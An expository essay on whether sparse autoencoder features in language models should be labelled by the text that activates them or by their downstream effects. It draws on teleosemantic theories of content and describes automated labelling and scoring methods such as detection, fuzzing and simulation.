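# Labelling Dictionary Features by What Activates Them or by What They Do Downstream

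## What a dictionary feature is and what a label claims about it

A dictionary feature is a direction inside a language model that a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks work internally, collect thousands or millions of these features and give each one a label in words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "brain sciences". The autoencoder supplies only numbers, so a person or, more often, another language model has to write the label. The label can be based on the text that activates the feature, or on how the model's later processing and output change when someone turns the feature up or down. These two kinds of evidence can suggest different labels. Philosophers of mind have a similar, long-running dispute over whether an internal state is about whatever causes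 it or about whatever the rest of the system uses it for.

### From text to scores for the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A few dozen layers then revise these vectors in turn. Each layer computes an update from the current vector at a position and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the current vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation vector. By the middle of the model, the vector that started as the entry for "bridge" also contains information about the words before it, so "bridge" after "Golden Gate" and "bridge" in a dentist's notes have quite different vectors.

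After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another table, the output matrix (or unembedding matrix), to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process. The earlier layers compute a middle-layer activation vector from the text, and the remaining layers use that vector to compute the scores.

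Studying neurons, the individual units inside each layer, has proved a poor way to find out what such a vector holds, because many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Image classifiers have them too, including one neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A single concept can also involve many neurons at once.

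Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to many concepts. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that gives each concept a nearly perpendicular direction can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and responds to all the concepts they represent. Concepts that are present together interfere somewhat, but the interference stays low as long as only a few are present at a time. Superposition is still a hypothesis. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for such neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and blamed faults in the network's architecture and weak research tools instead. But sparse autoencoders were developed from the superposition hypothesis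 and are easiest to understand in terms of it.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to take an activation vector apart and rebuild it from a few pieces. Two equations define it:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector from the language model. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature and far more rows than x has entries, and b_enc holds one offset per feature. The function σ sets negative values to zero; a common newer version, JumpReLU, also zeroes anything below a learned threshold. The output z is a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero for any given token. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, b_dec is a constant vector, and x̂ is the resulting approximation of x.

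Each feature has an encoder vector e (its row of W_enc) and a decoder vector d (its column of W_dec). If the product of e and x is 7 on some token and the feature's offset is −5, the activation is 2, and the decoder adds 2d to the reconstruction. If the product is 3 on another token, adding the offset gives −2, σ turns this into zero, and the feature contributes nothing.

Training adjusts all these numbers to lower a loss. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, the loss is

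‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term grows with the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which makes the code sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A dictionary therefore captures only part of what the model represents at that layer. Many features also go unused: about 65% of those in the largest dictionary never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

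### The reading side and the writing side

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector e reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector d is what the feature writes when it is active. People often speak of a feature as a single direction, usually d.

The loss does not require a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to match. The encoder vector has to separate the feature's signal from overlapping ones, whereas the decoder vector only has to supply the right piece of x. Liu and Deng measured how closely the vectors align using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In published dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the average was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), and it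 fell to about 0.55 in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average was well below the Gemma values at every depth.

Even with a perfect match, the two sides could concern different things, because the effect of a written vector depends on the layers that receive it. The autoencoder is not part of the model's computation in an ordinary run, so saying that a feature writes d means that x already contains, approximately, a component along d that later layers can respond to. Those layers may use it to raise the score of some word or to select which earlier positions to draw information from, or it may have no effect on them.

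Researchers test a feature's downstream effects by changing its activation. Steering means adding to the activation, or forcing it to a set value, while the model runs. Ablation means setting the activation to zero, which amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution from x, and observing what changes. Liu and Deng point out that ablation can check only claims about the writing side, because it removes what the feature contributes but doesn't test what activates it. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, doesn't require running the model. It multiplies d by the output matrix to show which tokens' scores the feature would raise or lower if its contribution went straight to the output.

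### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can mean either something inside a network or a property of the input, which causes a lot of confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for interpretability researchers, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly use "feature" for something inside a network, such as an edge detector in an early layer, but they also write of neurons that recognise dog-related features, which are properties of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for a property of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes for a direction in activation space.

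Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the distinction also separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which parts of it do the representing. Researchers can make progress on either question while still being quite wrong about the other.

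Here a feature is a vehicle, one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder with its encoder and decoder vectors. A label is a hypothesis about the feature's content, or at least people tend to read it that way. The autoencoder's training gives that hypothesis only limited support. A commenter on the philosopher's post distinguished between features that researchers find by local statistics and features that they find by impact on the entire computation. Sparse autoencoder features belong to the first group, because the loss depends only on activations at one layer. A direction can therefore enter the dictionary because it recurs in the data, regardless of how later layers use it.

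### What "Golden Gate Bridge" can mean

Templeton and colleagues gave the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to the best-known dictionary feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Someone who uses that label may mean that the feature is active on text about the bridge, that it makes the model talk about the bridge, or that it represents the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues tested the claims about activity and causation separately. For activity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text fitted the label for roughly a thousand activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, and Anthropic notes that they include passages in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The feature also responds to pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Weaker activations included other bridges,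 monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the label because the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge most of the time that the feature is active. Both observations can be true, because strong activations are rare and weak ones are common. The label fits the strongest activations much better than the rest. The test also checks only whether the bridge is present when the feature is active, not whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present.

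Evidence of what the feature causes comes from steering. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for a day to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. This shows what the feature does when an experimenter forces it up, but its effect may be subtler at the strengths that ordinary text produces.

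Neither result is enough to show that the feature represents the bridge. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. This description covers both what activates the component and what it does downstream, and deciding how to weigh the two when they conflict requires a theory of content. Claiming that the model believes something about the bridge would require still more.

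It is therefore safer to record which evidence a label rests on. An input label describes a feature from the passages on which it is strongly active, and an output label describes it from its effects on later processing or on the model's output. "Golden Gate Bridge" serves as both labels for the bridge feature, which is perhaps why the ambiguity is easy to miss. The same question arises for single neurons, which some researchers returned to studying in late 2026. Cammarata reports a "Titanic" neuron whose seemingly unrelated activations often come just before the word "boat". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output, although the automated description of what activates it does not mention that name.

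A feature's input label, which describes what activates it, can differ from its output label, which describes what it does downstream. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from one of Google's Gemma-2 models, feature 8827 at layer 22. Its output label is easy to write. Vocabulary projection gives "hair" in several spellings, and with the right amount of steering, the model continues "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. With stronger steering, it writes "hair" over and over. But none of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly is among the twenty it promotes most, so an input label would have to describe something other than the word "hair". It might describe the kind of phrase that tends to come just before the word, though that is only a guess.

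Feature 9508 at layer 8 is easy to label by its input because it is strongly active on the word "primary". Vocabulary projection also gives "primary", but the feature does not make the model say that word. Steering moderately with the feature produced an unremarkable sentence about a teacher, and steering strongly produced "school" again and again. The projection is probably misleading here because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. A direction that matches "primary" as an input will therefore also score highly for "primary" as an output, whether or not the feature makes the model say it.

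An output label based only on the steered text would be "school". Arad and colleagues instead describe the model as continuing the text as if the previous word had been "primary". If they are right, the later layers use the feature as information about the previous word, and an output label that described this effect on processing would be very close to the input label.

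## Two philosophical rules for what an internal state represents

Reading feature 9508's "school" outputs as a sign that the previous word was "primary" requires a rule for deriving a state's content, or what it represents, from a record of its causes and effects. Philosophers have worked out two such rules, mostly with animals in mind. Fred Dretske's rule, indicator semantics, starts from what a state reliably correlates with. Ruth Millikan's, consumer semantics, starts from how the rest of the system uses the state and the conditions under which that use succeeds. Both make content depend on function, meaning what a state or mechanism is for, so both are forms of teleosemantics.

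Some theories of content appeal to function because the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If the mental state represents whatever causes it, its content is "a cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out every other mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem, named for the "or" in the content.

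This problem arises when someone labels a feature from its activating examples. On the simple theory, a feature represents whatever activates it, so the label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature should include its weaker causes and read "the Golden Gate Bridge, or another bridge, or a monument, or a tourist attraction", and the feature could never be active by mistake. Shortening the label to "Golden Gate Bridge" treats some of the causes as errors, which needs a justification.

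### Indicator semantics

Dretske began by defining information. A signal carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1. For mental content, Dretske needed a version that did not mention what the receiver already knows, since knowledge itself has content. In that version, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions, which Dretske calls channel conditions, are met.

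Dretske uses a doorbell to show that the regularity can be local. Where only visitors ring doorbells, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin ringing them, a ring no longer indicates this. R can also indicate C without being caused by it, because the two may have a common cause. For example, if feature 8827 in a language model becomes active on phrases that lead up to the word "hair", the coming word cannot have caused the activation, since it is not yet in the input. The feature could still indicate, at least loosely, that "hair" is coming, because the earlier text accounts for both.

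Indication cannot be mistaken, because if R occurs without C, R does not indicate C on that occasion. Dretske allows for error by saying that a state represents C when it has acquired the function of indicating C, since a thing can fail to perform its function. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is half empty because its function is still to show how much fuel is there.

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) summarises an account in which a state can acquire this function through learning. Suppose an animal has a neural state N that tends to be active when food is near. Reaching out at those moments brings a reward, so learning connects N to the reaching movement, and N begins to trigger it. The connection formed because N indicated food, a fact Dretske calls the structuring cause. N now has the function of indicating food, even when something else activates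 it.

Dretske also found a hard case for the theory. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line up with magnetic north and steer them down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upward and die. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where the sediment is. But their function might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and in that case they worked perfectly. The magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

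It can also be unclear whether a feature represents a thing or the words for it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature indicates the bridge through text, so its function could be to indicate the bridge itself, the bridge as a topic, or certain strings of tokens. Dretske argued that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new signs of it, because then no fixed list of nearby signs could be what it represents instead. The bridge feature does fairly well by this standard, since it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. But the philosopher Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, which fixes its list of signs. The same objection applies to a model whose weights no longer change, because its list is already fixed.

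Buckner thinks Dretske faces a dilemma over whether indication requires a probability of exactly 1. If it does, content is fairly definite, because a state indicates whatever it was perfectly correlated with during learning. But then errors can occur only after learning or outside the learning environment, which is unrealistic, because animals make plenty of mistakes while they learn. If a lower probability is enough, errors are easy to allow for, but a state indicates many things at once. Buckner's example is a bird whose eating movements depend on a state that correlates, to differing degrees, with "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck". All of these also correlate with the reward, so learning by reward does not single one out. Language model features clearly have this second problem, because so many of them are active on several sorts of text.

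### Consumer semantics

In Millikan's 1984 theory, a representation always stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. The beaver that slaps its tail is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the muscles and the circuits that drive them.

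To find a representation's content, one first identifies the function of its consumer, which is whatever earlier consumers of that kind did that explains why the kind still exists. One then looks at the past occasions on which those consumers succeeded in the usual way, and asks what the representation had to correspond to for the response to succeed. Diving after a splash saves a beaver if there is danger and wastes energy if there is not, so the splash means danger. Millikan calls the conditions that explain those past successes "Normal", with a capital letter, whether or not they were frequent.

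In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) states the rule for a consumer that responds to a representation R with behaviour B and whose purpose is to achieve an end E. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E.

Papineau's treatment of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, shows the difference from Dretske most clearly. Papineau supposes, without claiming that this is true of real vervets, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Looking up takes little effort and missing an eagle can be fatal, so a monkey that often gives false alarms may well be the best kind of caller. Such a call lacks the strict indication that Dretske requires, but on consumer semantics it still means "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle.

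The complaint that the bridge feature is mostly active on unrelated text is serious by the standard of indication, but by Millikan's standard the proportion alone doesn't show whether the label is right. The label could be right if the many weak activations make little difference to later processing and the strong ones help the model only when the text is about the bridge. Someone would have to check both conditions.

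Millikan uses a mapping rule to assign content to a whole set of representations. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where nectar is, and the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the nectar's direction and distance. A new dance still has content because selection favoured the rule, not each dance. A feature's activation also comes in degrees, so a rule may map those degrees to content too, and a label that names only a topic leaves that rule out.

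### The frog under both rules

The standard test case is a frog. When something small and dark moves past, a state in the frog's visual system becomes active and the frog snaps. Usually it gets a fly, but a healthy frog will also snap at a passing speck of dirt. The state might represent a small, dark, moving thing, or a fly, or food, and which of these it represents determines which snaps are mistakes.

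| What the frog snaps at | If the content is "small, dark, moving thing" | If the content is "fly" | If the content is "frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Another small, dark, edible insect on the move | Correct | Error | Correct |
| A drifting speck of dirt | Correct | Error | Error |
| An experimenter's hand | Error | Error | Error |

Indicator semantics alone doesn't determine which column is right. In a pond where the only small, dark, moving things are edible flies, the state indicates all three conditions with probability 1. Karen Neander, who developed an input-based theory in Dretske's tradition, chose "small, dark, moving thing". On her view, the visual system has the function of producing the state in response to certain causes, and selection can only have favoured a responsiveness that frogs actually had. Frogs' eyes don't respond to nutritional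 value, so on this view snapping at dirt is not an error of representation, even though dirt doesn't feed the frog. Errors are still possible, since frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Millikan uses consumer semantics and concludes that the frog's internal state represents "frog food". The circuits and muscles that catch prey have the function of feeding the frog, and in the past they did so only when there was food where the tongue landed. Every snap at dirt is therefore an error, even if the eyes and brain are working perfectly. Papineau applies nearly the same rule but gets "flying insect", because he thinks the prey-catching system has its own job, which is to catch the insect. If the frog catches a fly and then cannot digest it, the stomach has failed, not the prey-catching system. So even people who accept the consumer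 rule can reach different answers, depending on where they draw the boundary of the consumer.

People who score labels make the same choice as these philosophers, usually without noticing. When they mark an activation as a false positive, they assume that, given what the feature represents, it should not have activated.

### Can content go beyond what the system detects?

It seems strange for a frog's visual state to represent "frog food" if nothing in the frog's eye can tell food from dirt. Paul Pietroski illustrates this objection with imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red things cause. They enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.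 On Millikan's rule, B represents something like "no snorf here". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red.

Millikan accepts the odd result. She argues that what a state represents is different from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could not think of anything as food, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Papineau's reply is more helpful here. He suspects that people who share Pietroski's intuition are imagining a richer creature, whose colour vision also helps it find apples or avoid blood. For that creature the consumer rule also gives "red", because redness is the one condition under which all those behaviours succeed.

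A language model is much more like the richer creature. Many later components can read a feature in a middle layer, and they may use it for different predictions. For example, the word "primary" makes "school" likely in one passage and "election" or "colour" in another. If later layers use feature 9508 in all of these ways, the condition under which all the uses succeed is that the previous word was "primary", so the consumer rule agrees with the input label. If its only use were to raise the score of "school", the consumer rule would support a narrower label. I know of no general argument that features have many uses, so this has to be tested for each feature.

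Neander's theory, which uses only the input side, gives "red" for the kimu directly. Because the visual system also responds to light, the theory needs an extra clause to rule out "light of a certain wavelength at the retina". Under this clause, the more distant cause is the content because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the red thing, and not the other way round. The clause might help with text. If a model responds to the tokens "Golden Gate" as a means of responding to the topic, the topic is the content. But whether one response is a means to another depends on what selection favoured, and activating examples alone cannot show that.

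Nicholas Shea keeps the consumer's role in fixing content and adds a role for the input. He objects, following Peter Godfrey-Smith, that consumer semantics makes a good kind of explanation circular. People often explain why an action succeeded by saying that the belief behind it was true. For example, John got a beer because he believed, truly, that there was one in the fridge. If the content of a belief is by definition the condition under which acting on it succeeds, that explanation is about as empty as saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep.

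In the theory that resulted, infotel-semantics, R still stands between a producer and a consumer, and C must still explain the consumer's past success. But R must also carry correlational information about C. As Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, reports the definition, this means that

P(C | R occurs) > P(C | R does not occur)

within some region and period, and for a natural reason as opposed to chance. The fact that R carried this information must also be part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists. This is a far weaker demand than Dretske's probability of 1, and the eagle call could meet it easily.

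Artiga thinks that consumer semantics can answer the charge of circularity without any addition, and that if it can't, Shea's version probably has the same problem. Millikan also replied to Shea, arguing that the truth of a representation can explain success without any mention of natural information. The dispute over circularity is still open, but Shea's combination can be attractive for other reasons. It requires a single condition that is both evident in what activates a state and able to explain why the state's effects are useful. Someone who has both activating examples and steering results can sensibly look for such a condition, and failing to find one is also informative.

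### Can a state have several contents?

Fodor also objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together in a frog's habitat, a mechanism that helps the frog catch one helps it catch the other, so natural selection seems unable to favour one description over the other. The usual reply is that selection can distinguish between properties that always occur together, provided that only one of them made a difference. For example, the heart makes a thumping noise whenever it pumps blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

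The reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both the prey's look and its food value made a difference there. The frog got fed by detecting something small, dark and moving, so the two properties are successive links in one causal chain. Nicholas Agar includes both in the content, "small, dark, moving food". Papineau instead looks for the most immediate job of the part in question, as he does with the prey-catching system.

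Other conditions could also end up in the content. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was oxygen in the air, the fly carried no disease, and no crow was nearby, but "uninfected fly with no crow about" seems wrong as the content. A natural way to exclude oxygen is to count only conditions specific to the state, since oxygen is present whether or not the state occurs. According to the later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Millikan excludes the crow by appealing to the producer. The visual system could have the function of tracking crow-free flies only if something in its input carried information about crows, and nothing does. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on what the system can detect, so it moves the consumer theory some way toward defining content by inputs.

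Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that some of this indeterminacy is acceptable in teleosemantics. A theory is semantically indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for more than one content. Bergman calls the set of qualifying contents the representation's "indeterminacy profile". A profile with several members can still exclude nearly everything. It may be indeterminate whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food", but it certainly doesn't mean "heron". The frog can also still make errors, since a snap at the experimenter's hand is wrong on every candidate in the table. I find this the most practical suggestion in the debate for labelling, where using one short phrase per feature forces a choice that the evidence may not support.

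### Where labelling practice falls short of the rules

Input labels seem to go with indicator semantics and output labels with consumer semantics. Neither match is exact.

A feature's activating examples are a sample of its causes. They help estimate how probable a condition is given that the feature is active, which is the probability Dretske's definition uses. But researchers choose the corpus and threshold for that estimate, and the probability may be quite different on other text, as with the doorbells and the squirrels. More importantly, a sample of causes doesn't specify the feature's function. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Certain cells early in the visual system respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. By correlation alone, they represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of visual texture,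 all at once. Correlation also gives no grounds for calling a response a misrepresentation.

This problem gets worse with size. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that covariance alone cannot determine what a state represents. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations between a model's activations and a given property become more numerous as models grow. The same worry applies to a dictionary of 34 million features, because someone who searches it for a feature that matches a chosen label has many chances to find an accidental match.

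On the output side, a list of a feature's effects does not by itself give the consumer content. A vervet that hears the eagle call looks up, but the call means "eagle", not "look up". In Papineau's letters, the list of effects gives B, the content is C, and getting from B to C requires the end E. For a model trained only to predict text, E is presumably a good prediction of the next token. Feature 8827 raises the score of "hair", which improves the prediction when "hair" is in fact the next word, so the consumer content would be something like "the next word is 'hair'". (A state might also work as an instruction, or as both a description and an instruction, which would change the answer.) For feature 9508, whose list is "school", the condition is that the previous word was "primary". The two lists look alike, but the first condition concerns the coming word and the second concerns a word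 already in the text.

Steering may not produce the effects that matter to Millikan, which are those that explained past success under the conditions in which it happened. Forcing a feature to several times its usual strength is more like stimulating the frog's brain with an electrode than showing it a fly. If the frog snaps, the experimenter learns that the state drives snapping, but not what snapping is good for. Baker and colleagues similarly note that scientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey, yet they still disagree about what it represents.

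### Where a trained network's functions come from

All of this assumes that the parts of a language model have functions. Teleosemanticists usually define a part's function by its history. Hearts are for pumping, for example, because pumping explains why hearts still exist. That history can be evolutionary, but Dretske relied on learning, and other philosophers accept any process that keeps some things and discards others because of what they do.

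Training looks like a process of that kind. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so arrangements that help tend to persist. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as a form of artificial selection. The comparison with evolution is loose, because the algorithm calculates which change would help, whereas mutations are random. Landau and Keren don't think the lack of an evolutionary past is decisive either. They discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea allows that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would gain it as Swampman learned from success and failure, and a network also learns a great deal.

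Dictionary features add a complication because the autoencoder is trained separately from the language model. Its training gives a feature only the function of helping to reconstruct an activation vector, which doesn't help decide whether the feature represents a bridge. Any function that would help decide this must belong to the direction inside the language model that the feature approximates. If the approximation is poor, that function can't be attributed to the feature.

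Even if the direction has a function from training, it may not represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) contends that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that features in a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning on human examples and judgements redirects them toward human beliefs, as people express those in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a language model's selection history borrows its connection with the world from human raters. If that is right, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is short for something like "what people write about the Golden Gate Bridge", and fine-tuning could change a feature's content while its activating examples stayed the same.

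Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they argue that at least some language models have internal states with meaning of their own. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they too doubt that predicting text is enough, but think that a model can gain functions that involve the world when later training pushes its outputs to fit the facts, and perhaps even from the examples in a prompt. The 2024 paper also points out that people often have only a second-hand connection, through language, with the things they talk about. That seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks text can never connect a model with a bridge, but it doesn't show that training selected for the connection.

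*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases a system's functions on people's purposes instead of its training history. A system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming those plates.

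The proposal allows for error, since a component misrepresents a condition when it has the function of carrying information about it but fails to. It also suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know why a model succeeds or fails at what people use it for now. However, it lets content vary with use. Suppose one company deploys a model to answer questions about San Francisco and another deploys the same model to write fiction set there. The weights, activating examples and effects of steering are the same in both products, but the bridge feature may have the function of tracking facts about the real bridge only in the first. A defender could accept this and point out that the same stone can be a doorstop in one house and a paperweight in another. The label would then hold only for a particular use of the model, which published feature labels do not normally specify.

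## Labelling a feature from the text that activates it

Published feature labels are usually input labels. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes down what they have in common. This procedure does not depend on what people use the model the feature comes from for.

### From a corpus to a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure for single neurons, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to sparse autoencoders and released their software as a library called Delphi.

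Their version starts by running ten million tokens of web text through the model, in passages of 256 tokens, and recording every feature's activation on every token. The choice of text matters because a feature that is never active on it can't be labelled from it. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, 15% were never active on this corpus, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data.

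For each feature, the software then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. It can take the passages that activate the feature most strongly or sample across the whole range, for example by drawing some from each decile of activation strength. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the passages with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. One feature was active on passages like "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label was, roughly, words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The short passages are a weakness, because some features depend on longer stretches of text.

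Last, a model scores the label on different passages, some that activate the feature and some that do not.

### Scoring a label

EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, treats a label as a classifier that predicts which passages will activate the feature. In its example, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers many passages where the feature is inactive, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets the strictest standard, requiring a neuron to be active on all and only the texts that refer to the labelled concept. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 neurons had high error rates.

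Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A language model reads the label and a passage and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI, which published the work, the vast majority of the labels for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually run it mostly on passages that strongly activate the neuron, where a label that is too broad can score well. For example, if a neuron activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", predictions based on the label "stop" will nearly always be right when nearly every "stop" in the test follows one of those words.

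Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to predict whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right token but omits the context the feature needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both. With Llama 70B as the scorer, either test costs $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, compared with about $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

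In generation scoring, a language model is given only the label and writes new sentences that should activate the feature. The score is the number that do. This quickly exposes labels that are too broad. If a feature activates on "don't stop" and "won't stop" but its label is just "stop", a sentence about a bus stop will fail to activate it. The method doesn't detect labels that are too narrow. If the label is "don't stop", every sentence containing that phrase will activate the feature, and the model has no reason to write "won't stop". When EleutherAI tested 300 labels for GPT-2 features this way, a significant fraction failed to produce activating sentences, though the model writing the sentences may have been part of the cause.

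It also helps to write sentences that should not activate the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave a language model agent tools for this. In one case, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature, and the feature turned out to respond to recorded evidence. The agent could also write pairs of sentences that differed only in the element named by the label.

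### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages. A feature is active on 200 of them, its label fits 300, and 150 are in both groups.

| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Feature inactive | 150 | 9,650 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The label fits 75% of the feature's activations (150 of 200), and the feature is active on 50% of the passages the label fits (150 of 300). People call these figures precision and recall, but which is which depends on the classifier being judged. If the label is treated as a classifier that predicts the feature, as EleutherAI does, recall is 75% and precision is 50%. The names swap if the feature is treated as a classifier that detects the concept. Writing out "of the activations" or "of the passages the label fits" is safer.

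Only the 75% corresponds to anything in Dretske's definition. It falls short of the probability of 1 that Dretske requires, but it easily meets Shea's weaker requirement because the label fits only 1.5% of the passages on which the feature is inactive. However, changing the label to "text" would raise the 75% to 100%, since a broader condition is always at least as probable as a narrower one. This is the disjunction problem again. The 50% figure penalises broad labels, but indicator semantics has no direct use for it.

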